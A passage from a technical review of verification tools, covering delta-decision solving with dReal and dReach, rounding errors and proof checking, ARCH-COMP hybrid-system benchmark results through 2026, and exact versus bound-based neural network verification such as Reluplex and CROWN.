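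### Adding differential equations

In *Satisfiability Modulo ODEs* (2013), Gao, Kong and Clarke extended pruning to differential equations. They treated the solution of an equation as a constraint linking the starting state, the elapsed time and the final state, so ranges for any two can narrow the range for the third.

Take x' = −x again, starting between 0.9 and 1.1. Can x be between 0.5 and 0.6 at some time up to 0.5?

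- Following the equation forwards, x cannot fall below 0.545 by time 0.5, so the final value lies in [0.545, 0.6].
- Even from 0.9, x needs at least 0.405 units of time to fall to 0.6, so the time lies in [0.405, 0.5].
- Following the equation backwards from these final values, x must have started at or below 0.99, so the starting value lies in [0.9, 0.99].

The program repeats these three steps until the ranges stop shrinking. A solution exists here because x falls from 0.9 to about 0.546 by time 0.5.

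dReal does not need a formula for the solution. It obtains enclosures from CAPD, a library for validated integration, and these enclosures can widen for the same reasons as flowpipes.

### Encoding a hybrid system as a formula

dReach asks whether a hybrid system can reach an unsafe state after a given number of jumps, with a time limit for each stay in a mode. For every stay, the formula has variables for the state on entry, the state on exit and the duration. Boolean variables record the mode.

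Suppose the thermostat from the first section starts at 20 degrees with the heater off, and temperatures above 25 are unsafe. For one jump, the formula combines these conditions:

- The temperature starts at 20 and follows x' = −0.2x for some time t₀.
- It is then 18, and the heater turns on.
- It follows x' = 6 − 0.2x for some time t₁ and ends above 25.
- At every moment of the second stay, it is at most 22.

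The last condition contradicts the third, so the formula is unsatisfiable. With δ = 0.001 its weakening is also unsatisfiable, so the solver must report that the formula is unsatisfiable. Without the last condition, the heater could stay on past 22 degrees, and the temperature would pass 25 after about 4.4 units of time. Conditions like the last one need a "for all" over time, which makes the formula harder to solve.

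A differential equation may permit several trajectories from the same state. A counterexample needs only one trajectory that satisfies the mode's condition throughout, but the encoding requires all of them to do so. Gao and colleagues therefore assume that, at any given moment, either all the trajectories satisfy the condition or none do. They conjecture that ordinary formulas cannot fully express the general case.

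dReach reports "safe" for up to k jumps if the formula for each number of jumps from 0 to k is unsatisfiable. This verdict applies to the exact model, with no tolerance. If any of the formulas is δ-satisfiable, dReach reports "δ-unsafe", which means that the system might be unsafe as modeled, or might become unsafe if the conditions in the model shifted by at most δ. In a model of a bouncing ball, for example, such a shift could let the ball bounce when its height is within δ of zero and rebound at a speed that differs by up to δ from the specified value.

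Gao and colleagues argue that engineers should treat such a system as unsafe, since no physical system matches its model exactly. This is reasonable for a controller but less useful for a theorem, because if the theorem is true without any margin, "δ-satisfiable" may be a permitted answer for every δ.

A "safe" answer covers only the chosen number of jumps and time limit. To cover unlimited time, a user can propose an invariant and ask the solver for a violation. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the invariant holds, at least within the bounded ranges of the variables. Finding a suitable invariant or controller is harder, because the formula has to state that some choice works for all states. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) presents δ-complete procedures for such formulas and applies them to control synthesis. Other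 researchers later used dReal to check stability proofs for neural network controllers.

### Formulas with hundreds of equations

The 2013 experiments used models of heart rhythm disorders, cancer treatment and electronic circuits, among others. The table shows some of the runs, which used a desktop computer with a 3.4 GHz processor.

| Model | Jumps | Differential equations | Variables | δ | Answer | Seconds |
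|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 3 | 20 | 44 | 0.001 | δ-satisfiable | 43 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 31 | 160 | 352 | 0.001 | δ-satisfiable | 8,486 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 55 | 280 | 616 | 0.001 | δ-satisfiable | 19,990 |
| Electronic oscillator | 2 | 18 | 42 | 0.001 | δ-satisfiable | 58 |
| Electronic oscillator | 11 | 72 | 168 | 0.01 | unsatisfiable | 7.8 |
| Bouncing ball with drag | 20 | 42 | 126 | 0.001 | δ-satisfiable | 2.2 |
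| Bouncing ball with drag | 40 | 82 | 246 | 0.001 | unsatisfiable | 0.3 |

The largest formula took about five and a half hours. Its 280 equations are 56 copies of a five-equation system, one for each stay in a mode before, between and after the 55 jumps. CAPD therefore has to enclose the solutions of only five equations at a time. Once the program has narrowed the range of possible states at the start of a stay, it uses the equations to narrow the range at the end.

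All runs with more than 82 equations returned "δ-satisfiable", so they found possible behaviours and did not prove safety. For the heart model, the behaviour dReal found resembled a separate simulation. The largest "unsatisfiable" formula took only 0.3 seconds, probably because pruning found a contradiction before dReal had to do much splitting. These results do not show how dReal performs on a large safety proof that needs a long search.

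The experiments published with dReach in 2014 used the same type of computer. A similar heart formula with seven jumps took 10 seconds, down from 699, but one for the bouncing ball with 20 jumps took 39 seconds, up from 0.6. For a quadcopter model with 68 equations and 161 variables, dReach took 14 seconds to find a behaviour that satisfied one specification and 3 seconds to rule out another.

### How far the tolerance reconciles the two approaches

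Gao and colleagues presented δ-completeness as a way to make numerical methods reliable enough for verification. Semidefinite solvers can report success with an invalid certificate, but dReal's tolerance can only cause false alarms.

Like dReach, Flow* may fail to prove that a safe system is safe, but it never declares an unsafe system safe. When Flow* fails to prove safety, its enclosure of the reachable states may be too large by any amount, whereas a "δ-unsafe" result from dReach means that a violation exists within the known tolerance δ.

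The guarantee that the search will halt is less useful in practice because the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. Splitting each of six ranges into 1,000 pieces gives 10¹⁸ boxes. Pruning usually avoids most of this work, but not always. The proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, relies on hundreds of inequalities. These typically have only about six variables but many nonlinear operations. dReal proved 107 of 916 such formulas with a limit of five minutes each. The heart formula was easier to handle, despite its 616 variables, because its equations tie most of them together.

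The user also has to choose δ, and its meaning depends on how the formula is written. Multiplying x² = −0.0005 by 1,000 gives the equivalent equation 1000x² = −0.5, but with δ = 0.001, "δ-satisfiable" is now wrong, because |1000x² + 0.5| is always at least 0.5. Changing a model's units from metres to millimetres can have the same effect. A single δ may also be negligible for one variable and large for another, so a "δ-unsafe" answer indicates fragility only if the user has scaled the constraints sensibly.

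A smaller δ reduces false alarms but can increase the running time. In the 2013 experiments the increase was often modest. Reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the time for the oscillator with two jumps from 53 to 58 seconds, and for the bouncing ball with 20 jumps from 0.6 to 2.2 seconds. The answer was "δ-satisfiable" in both cases, so these times do not show how much a smaller δ slows the solver when it has to rule out every box.

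### When the interval library is wrong

An "unsatisfiable" answer is exact only if the computed intervals contain the true values. While building dReal, its developers found that a standard C library in Ubuntu 12.10 violated basic properties of sine. Gao, Kong and Clarke (2014) report in *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions* that, with upward rounding, the library returned more than 10⁵³ for sin(−2.437592), whose correct value is about −0.65. They warn that the library's errors caused bugs in every constraint solver that used it.

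They remedied this by turning each "unsatisfiable" answer into a proof that a separate program can check. Suppose the solver has to show that y = x and y = x² have no common solution in the box where x is between 1.5 and 2 and y is between 1 and 2. Where x is at least 1.7, y − x² lies between −3 and −0.89, so the second equation cannot hold. The proof lists such a fact for each part of the box, and the steps showing that the parts cover the whole box.

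The checker needs only simple interval arithmetic, which it can carry out to as many digits as necessary. It does not depend on the solver's more complicated pruning methods being correct. If it cannot confirm a fact directly, it splits that part of the box and requests a more detailed proof from the solver.

The checker confirmed 72 of the 107 Kepler formulas that dReal proved. One proof, which the solver found in 1.7 seconds, had more than two million lines and took 204 seconds to check. In another case, the solver finished in 0.01 seconds, but the checker generated 8,191 subproblems and ran out of time after five minutes. The unconfirmed answers may all be correct. Some depend on facts that a numerical algorithm establishes quickly but simple interval arithmetic does not.

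*Descriptive Control Theory* (2014), a research proposal that presents dReal, describes the solver's proofs as easy to check in an interactive theorem prover. This was optimistic, since Gao and colleagues still listed implementing their checker in standard proof assistants as future work that year.

The proposal also describes dReal as a very active project since 2012, but that description is too old to show whether anyone still maintained dReal or dReach in 2025 and 2026. Anyone using either tool now should check which versions of CAPD and the mathematical library it depends on, because an error in either library could produce a false "unsatisfiable".

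## 2015–2026: testing the hybrid-system tools against each other

Proofs and checkers can guard against some errors in a verification tool, but most hybrid-system tools have neither. Developers can also find errors by running several tools on the same problem and comparing the results, which is called differential testing. Nguyen, Schilling and colleagues automated this for hybrid systems in *Runtime verification for hybrid analysis tools* (2015).

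One testing program generates a random hybrid automaton. A translator called HyST converts it into the input formats of SpaceEx, Flow*, dReach, another analysis tool called HyCreate, and the commercial simulation environment Simulink/Stateflow. The program runs all five and compares the outputs. If two results conflict, it saves the model for a person to check for a possible bug, then generates the next one. Preliminary runs exposed a few bugs in the tools' analysis methods and others in an earlier version of HyST.

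Two tools can give different bounds and both be correct. For x' = −x with x starting between 0.9 and 1.1, the largest possible value at time 1 is about 0.405. Upper bounds of 0.41 and 1.2 are both correct, though the second is imprecise. But if a tool gives an upper bound of 0.39 and a simulation reaches 0.40, either the tool or the simulator has a bug.

Differential testing can miss a bug in a library that several tools share, because those tools can agree on a wrong answer. It is also unlikely to catch unsound rounding, because an error in the sixteenth digit rarely changes the verdict on a random model.

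### A competition without a ranking

ARCH-COMP has compared tools on a larger scale every year since 2017. Abate, Althoff and colleagues describe its unusually lenient rules in *The ARCH-COMP Friendly Verification Competition for Continuous and Hybrid Systems*. The participants choose most of the problems together and tune their own tools for each one, whereas in many software verification contests the organisers run each tool on problems that its developers have not seen. The reports do not rank the tools, although the workshop audience votes for a winner in each category.

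Abate and colleagues defend this format because the tools have no common input language and choosing their many settings, such as the step length, takes expert knowledge. The published times are therefore those that a tool's developers can achieve, and a new user should expect longer ones.

ARCH-COMP had not used certificates when Abate and colleagues wrote. They point out that whether a condition is an invariant is undecidable in general, even within a single mode, so checking a certificate can be as hard as solving the original problem. Polynomial barrier certificates for polynomial systems are an exception, because an exact procedure can check them. Tools usually cannot write down a counterexample exactly either, because the states along its trajectory involve irrational numbers.

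The competition relies instead on participants to scrutinize each other's submissions, and a surprisingly good result attracts attention. Abate and colleagues report no cheating, but several results turned out to be good only because of accidental errors in a model or specification. The benchmarks can be wrong as well. One originally required a spacecraft to stay below 0.05 metres per second near its target. A counterexample showed that the spacecraft could not meet this limit, so it was raised to 0.055.

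Another safeguard is to pair a safe problem with a nearly identical unsafe one. In a benchmark about heat spreading through a block, for example, the temperature at the centre peaks at 0.02966, so a tool should find that this value is reachable and that 0.02976 is not. Without such pairs, a program that always answered "safe" would do very well, since most of the benchmarks are safe.

Independent evaluators also rerun the submissions. In the early years they installed each tool by hand, which took about an hour per tool. By 2026 participants submitted a container with everything the tool needed, and an automated system ran the tools on the same hardware and archived the results, as Holzinger and Ladner (2026) describe in *ARCH-COMP26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*. A rerun can confirm that a program produces the reported answer, but not that the answer is correct.

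### Rounding policies in 2020

Six tools entered the nonlinear category in 2020, and their treatment of rounding errors ranged from none to a machine-checked proof. The table lists their rounding policies and some of their run times in seconds, taken from Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2020), *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report*. A dash means that the tool did not finish.

| Tool | Rounding errors | Oscillators, μ = 1 | Oscillators, μ = 2 | Laub-Loomis, W = 0.1 |
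|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariadne | enclosed | 56 | 9,838 | 1,066 |
| CORA | ignored | 8.0 | 122 | 39 |
| DynIbex | enclosed | 517 | – | 1,535 |
| Flow* | enclosed | 3.6 | 3,725 | 4.0 |
| Isabelle/HOL | enclosed by proved algorithms | – | – | 575 |
| JuliaReach | enclosed | 0.4 | 38 | 1.4 |

The oscillators are two coupled van der Pol systems, each with a position and a velocity. They settle into a cycle, which has sharper turns when the parameter μ is larger. With μ = 1, the tools had to show that the velocities, which start between 2.35 and 2.45, stay below 2.75 for 7 units of time. The Laub-Loomis model describes enzyme activity with seven variables. Each may start anywhere within W of a given value, and for W = 0.1 the tools had to show that the fourth variable stays below 5 for 20 units of time.

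CORA's developers wrote that they ignored rounding because the toolbox is meant for trying out new algorithms quickly, and rounding usually has a negligible effect for that purpose. The Laub-Loomis run makes this plausible. At the end of the run, CORA's range for the fourth variable was 0.12 wide, while a single rounding in the 64-bit format changes a value of that size by less than 10⁻¹⁵, so rounding errors would have to grow enormously to matter. But because CORA ignores rounding, it cannot warn users when the effect is not negligible.

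At the other extreme, Fabian Immler used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove every algorithm in his entry correct, from the rounding of single operations to the way the program encloses the solution of a differential equation. A bug like the faulty sine function that dReal's developers found could occur only outside the proved part.

Isabelle/HOL finished neither version of the oscillator problem, because its algorithms would have had to divide the starting set into too many pieces. The machine-checked proof was probably not the main obstacle, since Isabelle/HOL was often as fast as DynIbex or faster, and DynIbex uses the same basic method without such a proof. On a model of nutrients and plankton, the two took 11 and 12 seconds. On a quadrotor model, Isabelle/HOL took about 40 seconds and DynIbex about 870. The Isabelle/HOL times are approximate because they were converted from runs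 on a laptop. Immler had left out the more sophisticated algorithms and did not expect competitive times.

### A conservation law proved in 0.2 seconds

The 2026 results include a problem that suits a symbolic prover almost perfectly. Robertson's reaction has three substances with concentrations x, y and z:

- x' = −αx + βyz
- y' = αx − βyz − γy²
- z' = γy²

The reaction starts with x = 1 and y = z = 0, and the tools follow it for 40 seconds. At the end, their range for x + y + z must be narrower than 10⁻⁵. There is only one starting state and no disturbance, so the true width is zero and any width a tool reports is its own error.

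The system is hard to follow numerically because its variables change at very different speeds. With α = 0.4 and γ = 10⁷, y climbs to nearly 0.0002 within a thousandth of a second and then changes slowly for the rest of the run. The numerical tools need between 25,960 steps (CORA) and 320,181 steps (JuliaReach). The nonlinear *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) gives the times below, in seconds. β is 100 in the first case and 1,000 in the other two.

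| Tool | γ = 10³ | γ = 10⁵ | γ = 10⁷ | Final width, γ = 10⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariadne | 111 | 450 | 594 | 3.8·10⁻⁶ |
| CORA | 151 | 239 | 310 | 8.3·10⁻⁶ |
| DynIbex | 831 | 5,589 | 6,432 | 7.6·10⁻⁶ |
| JuliaReach | 25 | 92 | 217 | 6.5·10⁻¹⁰ |
| KeYmaera X | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

KeYmaera X proves that the sum x + y + z never changes, without computing how the reaction evolves. Adding the three right-hand sides cancels the αx, βyz and γy² terms, so the sum has derivative zero. The proof takes 326 steps and holds for all values of α, β and γ, every starting state and unlimited time, so it covers all three columns.

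The theorem does not describe the individual concentrations, since their sum would be constant even if nothing reacted. The numerical tools enclose x, y and z at every moment, so an engineer could use their results to check that y never exceeds some limit. The contest measured only the width of the enclosure of the sum, which is the only one of these quantities that can be found immediately by algebra.

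A predator-prey benchmark, x' = 3x − 3xy and y' = xy − y, has a similar conserved quantity, e^(−x−3y)·x·y³. KeYmaera X proved in 1.7 seconds that this quantity stays constant for all positive populations and unlimited time. The benchmark also requires counting how often the trajectories cross a small circle that some of them barely touch. Four numerical tools did this in 1.6 to 81 seconds. KeYmaera X turns the problem into a statement of real arithmetic, which its external solvers could not handle.

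### Coupled oscillators with an uncertain spring

The oscillator problem has become harder since 2020. The coupling strength b, which was effectively fixed at 1, can now take any value from 1 to 3. The starting ranges, the speed limit and the 7 units of time are the same as in the old μ = 1 problem.

| Tool | Seconds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| JuliaReach | 0.4 | full task |
| CORA | 571 | full task, starting set split into 13 parts |
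| DynIbex | 1,028 | five partial cases |
| PRoTECT | 338 | certificate valid within a tolerance of 10⁻⁷ |
| KeYmaera X | 6 | b = 1 only, for 0.1 units of time |
| Ariadne | – | did not finish |

JuliaReach was more than 800 times as fast as the next tool. DynIbex's time is for a reduced task, in which each case holds one variable at an extreme value. Geretti and colleagues (2026) call this a partial worst-case analysis.

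Unlike Robertson's reaction, this problem has no convenient cancellation for KeYmaera X to use, so the prover has to certify a Taylor model, the polynomial enclosure that Flow* and JuliaReach also use. The proof took 54 million steps and covered only one value of b and a seventieth of the required time span. The same task took 35 seconds in 2025, when the prover used Wolfram Engine for the arithmetic instead of Z3. The developer describes the tactic for certifying Taylor models as an early preview.

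The KeYmaera X version also counts a state as unsafe only if both velocities are at least 2.75. The benchmark writes the unsafe set as y₁,₂ ≥ 2.75, which could equally mean that a state is unsafe if either velocity is at least 2.75. A difference like this can go unnoticed because the competition defines its problems in prose and every tool has its own input language.

PRoTECT was new to the category in 2026. It uses sum-of-squares programs to search for polynomial barrier certificates, trying several degrees in parallel. Its developer extended it for this problem so that one certificate covers every b from 1 to 3 and may depend on time. The semidefinite solvers had numerical difficulties, and the certificate holds only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁷.

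That is not a proof, because the false invariant that Roux refuted had even smaller reported errors. PRoTECT's certificate may well be valid, but the report describes no exact check. The results table lists 338 seconds for PRoTECT and 0.4 for JuliaReach, without mentioning the tolerance.

The 2026 report is inconsistent about CORA. Its text says that numerical problems prevented Ariadne and CORA from finishing in a reasonable time, but its table gives CORA 571 seconds, and the report describes the settings that worked and plots the resulting set. The 2025 report by Geretti and colleagues contains the same sentence alongside a time of 526 seconds, so the sentence is probably left over from an earlier year. Similarly, the Robertson discussion still attributes a "significantly higher computation time" to JuliaReach on the hardest case, which was true in 2025 (3,810 seconds) but not in 2026,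 when JuliaReach was the fastest numerical tool. CORA therefore very likely did finish. The containers and reruns help catch errors in the tables, but the text has no comparable check.

### Laub-Loomis after six years

The Laub-Loomis problem has not changed since 2020, so it shows how the tools have developed. The next table gives the 2026 times in seconds for three sizes of starting set, and the final range of the fourth variable for the largest set.

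| Tool | W = 0.01 | W = 0.05 | W = 0.1 | Final width, W = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariadne | 24 | 99 | 299 | 0.21 |
| CORA | 9.3 | 17 | 248 | 0.060 |
| DynIbex | 12 | 29 | 1,820 | 2.07 |
| JuliaReach | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.031 |
| PRoTECT (unlimited time) | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | – |
| KeYmaera X (0.1 units of time) | 12.8 | 12.8 | 12.7 | – |

For W = 0.1, the fourth variable starts in a range 0.2 wide. The trajectories draw together, and JuliaReach's final range is 0.031 wide. DynIbex's is 2.07 wide, even though DynIbex divided the starting set into 64 pieces. If JuliaReach's enclosure is correct, almost all of that width is overestimation. Both results still prove safety, which requires only that the range never reach 5.

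PRoTECT did more than the task required, since its certificate covers unlimited time. The size of the starting set did not affect its speed. It produces no ranges and relies on the same kind of floating-point solver as before. The report describes no exact check of this certificate either.

Progress since 2020 has been uneven. For W = 0.1, Ariadne became more than three times faster, but its final range more than doubled. After switching to an algorithm that chooses its own settings, CORA became six times slower but halved its final range. DynIbex and JuliaReach hardly changed. Some of the differences in speed may be due to hardware.

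The larger gains came from retuning. JuliaReach's time on the hardest Robertson case fell from 3,810 seconds in 2025 to 217 in 2026. Its developers attribute the speedup mainly to changing the settings partway through the run, so a user who didn't know to do this might have waited about an hour for the same answer.

### Jumps, disturbances and larger models

The remaining nonlinear benchmarks are closer to engineering practice, and fewer tools can handle them. In the spacecraft problem, the spacecraft may abort its approach at any moment between minutes 120 and 150, so the jump can occur anywhere along a long stretch of the flowpipe. CORA finished in 37 seconds, JuliaReach in 61 and DynIbex in 141. Ariadne created a separate branch for each possible jump, which produced a huge number of branches that it could not merge.

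A traffic benchmark tests whether an automated car stays clear of obstacles despite measurement errors and disturbances. JuliaReach took 32 seconds, CORA 152 and DynIbex 573, and the table lists all three as successful. But JuliaReach cannot represent disturbances that vary over time, so its developers treated each one as an unknown constant. The benchmark allows a disturbance to push the car left and then right. JuliaReach's result does not cover this case, and its careful rounding cannot correct for that because the model leaves the case out.

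KeYmaera X proved part of the traffic problem in 2025 but produced no result for it in 2026, because its developers introduced a bug while moving the tool to a new version of its programming language. The proof still succeeds, but the proved statement fails a final check that it exactly matches the original, so the tool reports nothing, which is better than reporting a result it could not confirm.

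Only CORA solved the largest nonlinear problem, a power grid that has to recover from a brief fault. The model has 15 variables that follow differential equations and 27 more linked to them by algebraic equations. CORA took 299 seconds, using a decomposition designed for power systems. DynIbex analyzed only the first half second of the required five.

### Two tools left for linear systems

Linear differential equations are easier, and tools can handle far more variables, but participation has fallen most in this category. Seven tools entered in 2017, nine in 2018, eight in 2020 and four in 2021. In 2022 only CORA and JuliaReach remained. Verse joined them in 2023, but in 2026 only two tools entered again, as Althoff, Carraro and colleagues (2026) report in the linear *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*.

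The problems have grown over this period. The heat benchmark divides a block into small cubes, with one variable for each cube. With 125,000 variables, CORA took 1,193 seconds. JuliaReach took 3,180 seconds and solved only a version that checks the temperature every 0.02 time units instead of continuously. Neither tool solved the version with a million variables, for which the matrix alone would take up eight terabytes if stored in full.

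On smaller hybrid problems, the order often reversed. For a vehicle powertrain with 51 variables, CORA took 227 seconds and JuliaReach took 0.009 seconds. CORA was the only tool to prove a property for unlimited time. The property concerned the distances between vehicles in a platoon that may lose radio contact. CORA computed the reachable set up to time 50, enlarged it by 1% and checked that the system returned to the enlarged set. This is a version of the stopping test that Maler describes.

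The linear category also has problems that developers cannot tune their tools for, because the server generates random systems during the evaluation. It places the unsafe states close to the reachable set, so that an imprecise tool fails. CORA solved all six sizes, up to 5,000 variables, each in at most 46 seconds. JuliaReach, which halved its step length until it got an answer, solved the systems with 10 and 50 variables. For 100 variables, the table lists 779 seconds for JuliaReach, but the text reports a crash. Althoff and colleagues consider these problems the best guide to how a tool performs in practice, since most users have neither the time nor the knowledge to tune it.

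Their report does not mention how either tool treats rounding errors in this category. The category is also a weak differential test because it has only two entrants. If their results conflict, there is no third result to help identify which one is wrong.

### Whether rounding control costs speed

The competition results don't suggest that tools must ignore rounding errors to be fast. In 2020 CORA was the only nonlinear entrant that ignored them, and JuliaReach was faster on both oscillator problems and all three Laub-Loomis problems. Flow*, which also encloses rounding errors, was faster than CORA on four of these five. The 2026 descriptions of Ariadne, DynIbex and JuliaReach still include a guarantee that their results account for rounding. CORA's description no longer mentions rounding, so it is unclear whether CORA still ignores it.

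This comparison was uncontrolled because the tools use different algorithms and programming languages. A fair test would run one tool with its rounding control switched on and off. Rounding control certainly takes some time. Changing the processor's rounding direction is slow enough that JuliaReach's interval library avoids it, using ordinary operations and a technique that recovers their exact error.

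JuliaReach also limits how much of its computation must account for rounding errors. It first computes an approximate solution with no guarantee, then repeats the calculation with intervals to find an error bound, and tests that bound with a Picard iteration. The differences in running time between methods are much larger than enclosing rounding errors could plausibly explain. DynIbex and JuliaReach both enclose these errors, but their times on the largest Laub-Loomis problem differ by a factor of about 2,000.

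Speed therefore doesn't explain well why tools in this category ignore rounding. Programming effort explains it better, especially for a toolbox like CORA, whose developers want to add new algorithms quickly. Proving the algorithms correct takes far more effort still, and no tool with such a proof has entered the nonlinear category since Isabelle/HOL left.

### Fewer tools, with more methods in each

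The nonlinear category had six entrants in both 2020 and 2026. Ariadne, CORA, DynIbex and JuliaReach took part in both years, while KeYmaera X and PRoTECT had replaced Flow* and Isabelle/HOL by 2026. Kaa and Verse took part only between those years. All six tools in 2020 computed enclosures of the reachable states, but in 2026 KeYmaera X and PRoTECT looked for proofs or certificates instead.

A tool could leave the competition while still performing well. Flow* was among the fastest in 2020, when it solved that year's spacecraft problem in 8.9 seconds, against 20 for JuliaReach and 29 for CORA, but it did not take part in 2021. Participation takes work every year, and a tool with one or two developers can drop out when they turn to something else. The fall from eight linear tools to two is therefore weak evidence that the remaining two had better methods.

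The tools that compute reachable sets have converged. CORA and JuliaReach each include zonotopes, support functions and Taylor models, methods that different tools introduced between 2005 and 2013. Both also take part in the category for neural network controllers. SpaceEx last entered the linear category in 2021, but CORA and JuliaReach can still read its file format.

Numerical tools and theorem provers have borrowed from each other more cautiously. KeYmaera X can now certify a Taylor model, and PRoTECT's barrier certificates have gained time limits because the competition's problems have them. Neither has replaced a flowpipe tool. In 2026 KeYmaera X fully met the stated target on only one of the seven nonlinear benchmarks, Robertson's reaction, and PRoTECT produced certificates for two. No tool that computes reachable sets proved anything for all parameter values. The choice between the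 two kinds of tool still depends mainly on whether the user wants a result for all parameter values or a bound for one particular machine.

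## 2017–2023: neural network verification moves from exact solving to bounds

Neural network verification researchers moved from exact to numerical methods much faster. In 2017, a solver called Reluplex worked through a network's cases exactly and handled networks ten times larger than earlier methods could. Within about five years, the leading tools instead computed bounds on the output and split the problem into cases only where the bounds were too loose.

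### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, computes max(0, x). It is active if its input x is positive and inactive otherwise. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method, which finds values that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs. The program treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows values that violate output = max(0, input).

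The paper's running example is the network y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which computes |x|. The paper describes the output as always identical to the input, but this is true only if x is not negative. The question is whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1 when x lies between 0 and 1.

1. All variables start at 0. This is too small for y, so the program raises y to 0.5.
2. Since y is the sum of the two ReLU outputs, the program sets the first output to 0.5.
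3. The input of that ReLU is still 0, which doesn't match its output, so the program raises the input to 0.5.
4. That input equals x, so x becomes 0.5. The second ReLU now has input −0.5 and output 0, which match. The answer is yes, with x = 0.5.

The program needed no case split here. It splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. It then considers two cases, first with the unit active and then with it inactive. It also tightens the bounds on each variable throughout the search. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, these bounds fixed the state of all the others.

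Reluplex's developers tested it on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. The networks replaced a two-gigabyte lookup table with less than three megabytes of data. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to an intruder, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for possible advisories, and the lowest score determines which advisory is chosen.

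On eight simple problems with a four-hour limit, the SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, Yices and MathSAT solved two each, and the commercial optimizer Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, each in at most 93 seconds. Realistic properties took much longer. Reluplex took about 110 hours in total to prove for 41 networks that the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit when the intruder is distant and slow, and it timed out on the other four networks. In another case, it took 11 hours to find an input for which a network's output differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy.

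Reluplex's algorithm was exact, but its implementation used 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. Katz and colleagues chose it because a large network can require millions of simplex steps, and they estimated that exact fractions usually make such steps at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt the equations from the original ones if it exceeded 10⁻⁶. They acknowledged that this "does not guarantee soundness" and proposed exact replay or externally checkable proofs as future work. Reluplex, the best-known exact solver for networks, used rounded arithmetic from the start, unlike HyTech and PHAVer, which had computed with exact fractions before numerical tools overtook them.

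### Bounds that remember the input

The same small network shows how the newer methods work. If x ranges from −1 to 1, each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts |x| between 0 and 2. If the program splits the range at x = 0, one ReLU is inactive in each half and the other lies between 0 and 1, so both halves give the true range, [0, 1].

Linear bounds give the same result without a split. On this range, max(0, x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) is never above (1 − x)/2. When the program adds the two lines, x cancels and the sum is 1, whereas interval arithmetic loses this cancellation.

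In general, suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Its output then satisfies

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. The program is free to choose α for each unit, and the choice can decide whether a proof succeeds. Take the network from the first section, y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5), with x between 0 and 1, and the question whether y ≤ 0.8. The first unit always equals x. The second is at least α(x − 0.5), so y is at most x − α(x − 0.5), which is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − α/2. With α = 0 the bound is 1 and the proof fails. Any α of at least 0.4 proves the property, and α = 1 gives the exact maximum, 0.5.

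Sometimes no choice of α is enough. The function

max(0, x + 1) − 2·max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1)

has a single peak of height 1 at x = 0. For x between −2 and 2, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4, and the best linear bound is 2. If the program splits on the sign of x, the middle unit becomes exactly linear in each half, the ranges of the other two units shrink, and the upper bound is 1 on both sides.

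This combination is called branch and bound. The program computes bounds and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise it looks for a counterexample, splits on a neuron or an input, and repeats this on each part. Huan Zhang and colleagues published the linear bound method CROWN in 2018, and Rudy Bunel and colleagues described network verification as branch and bound in the same year. In 2021, α-CROWN refined the method by improving the slopes with gradient ascent, and β-CROWN refined it by building the conditions from each split into the bounds. The tool α,β-CROWN combines the two.

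Once branch and bound has fixed every ReLU as active or inactive, the remaining problem is a linear program. In exact arithmetic, it can therefore settle any question about a ReLU network that Reluplex can. Hybrid-system tools that adopted flowpipes generally gave up this kind of completeness.

A result from VNN-COMP, an annual contest in which researchers have compared their tools since 2020, indicates how much the splitting contributes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that SuperSimple, an entrant that searched for counterexamples and computed CROWN bounds but never split, proved 54 of the ACAS Xu properties, while α,β-CROWN, which does split, proved 139. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor (GPU), but this probably mattered little for such small networks.

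### Layers compared with time steps

A network's bounds lose precision from layer to layer, much as a flowpipe does from one time step to the next. If each layer rotates its two inputs and adds a constant large enough to keep both units active, interval bounds show the same wrapping effect as the boxes around the rotating square.

CROWN also uses the same remedy as Le Guernic and Girard's support functions, which carry a direction backwards by multiplying it by the transposed matrix. To bound a weighted sum of the outputs, CROWN starts from the output weights and multiplies them by each layer's transposed matrix, from last to first, until it has a linear function of the inputs. It evaluates that function on the input box only at the end. If every ReLU is active, both calculations are exact.

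Each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative adds error. If the input ranges from −1 to 1, the upper bounding line is 0.5 too high at zero. If loose bounds from earlier layers have doubled that range, the line is 1 too high. Looser bounds in one layer therefore cause larger errors in later layers, and a Taylor model's remainder grows over time for a similar reason.

A network tool that halves an input range does what dReal does to a box. This works for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a small colour photograph would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Tools therefore split on neurons in larger networks. PyRAT, a French tool based on zonotopes, splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger ones. A neuron split resembles a guard in a hybrid system, because it divides the states according to the sign of an expression. It is easier to handle than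 a guard in a flowpipe, because the tool only has to add one linear condition to its bounds instead of enclosing an awkward intersection in a new zonotope.

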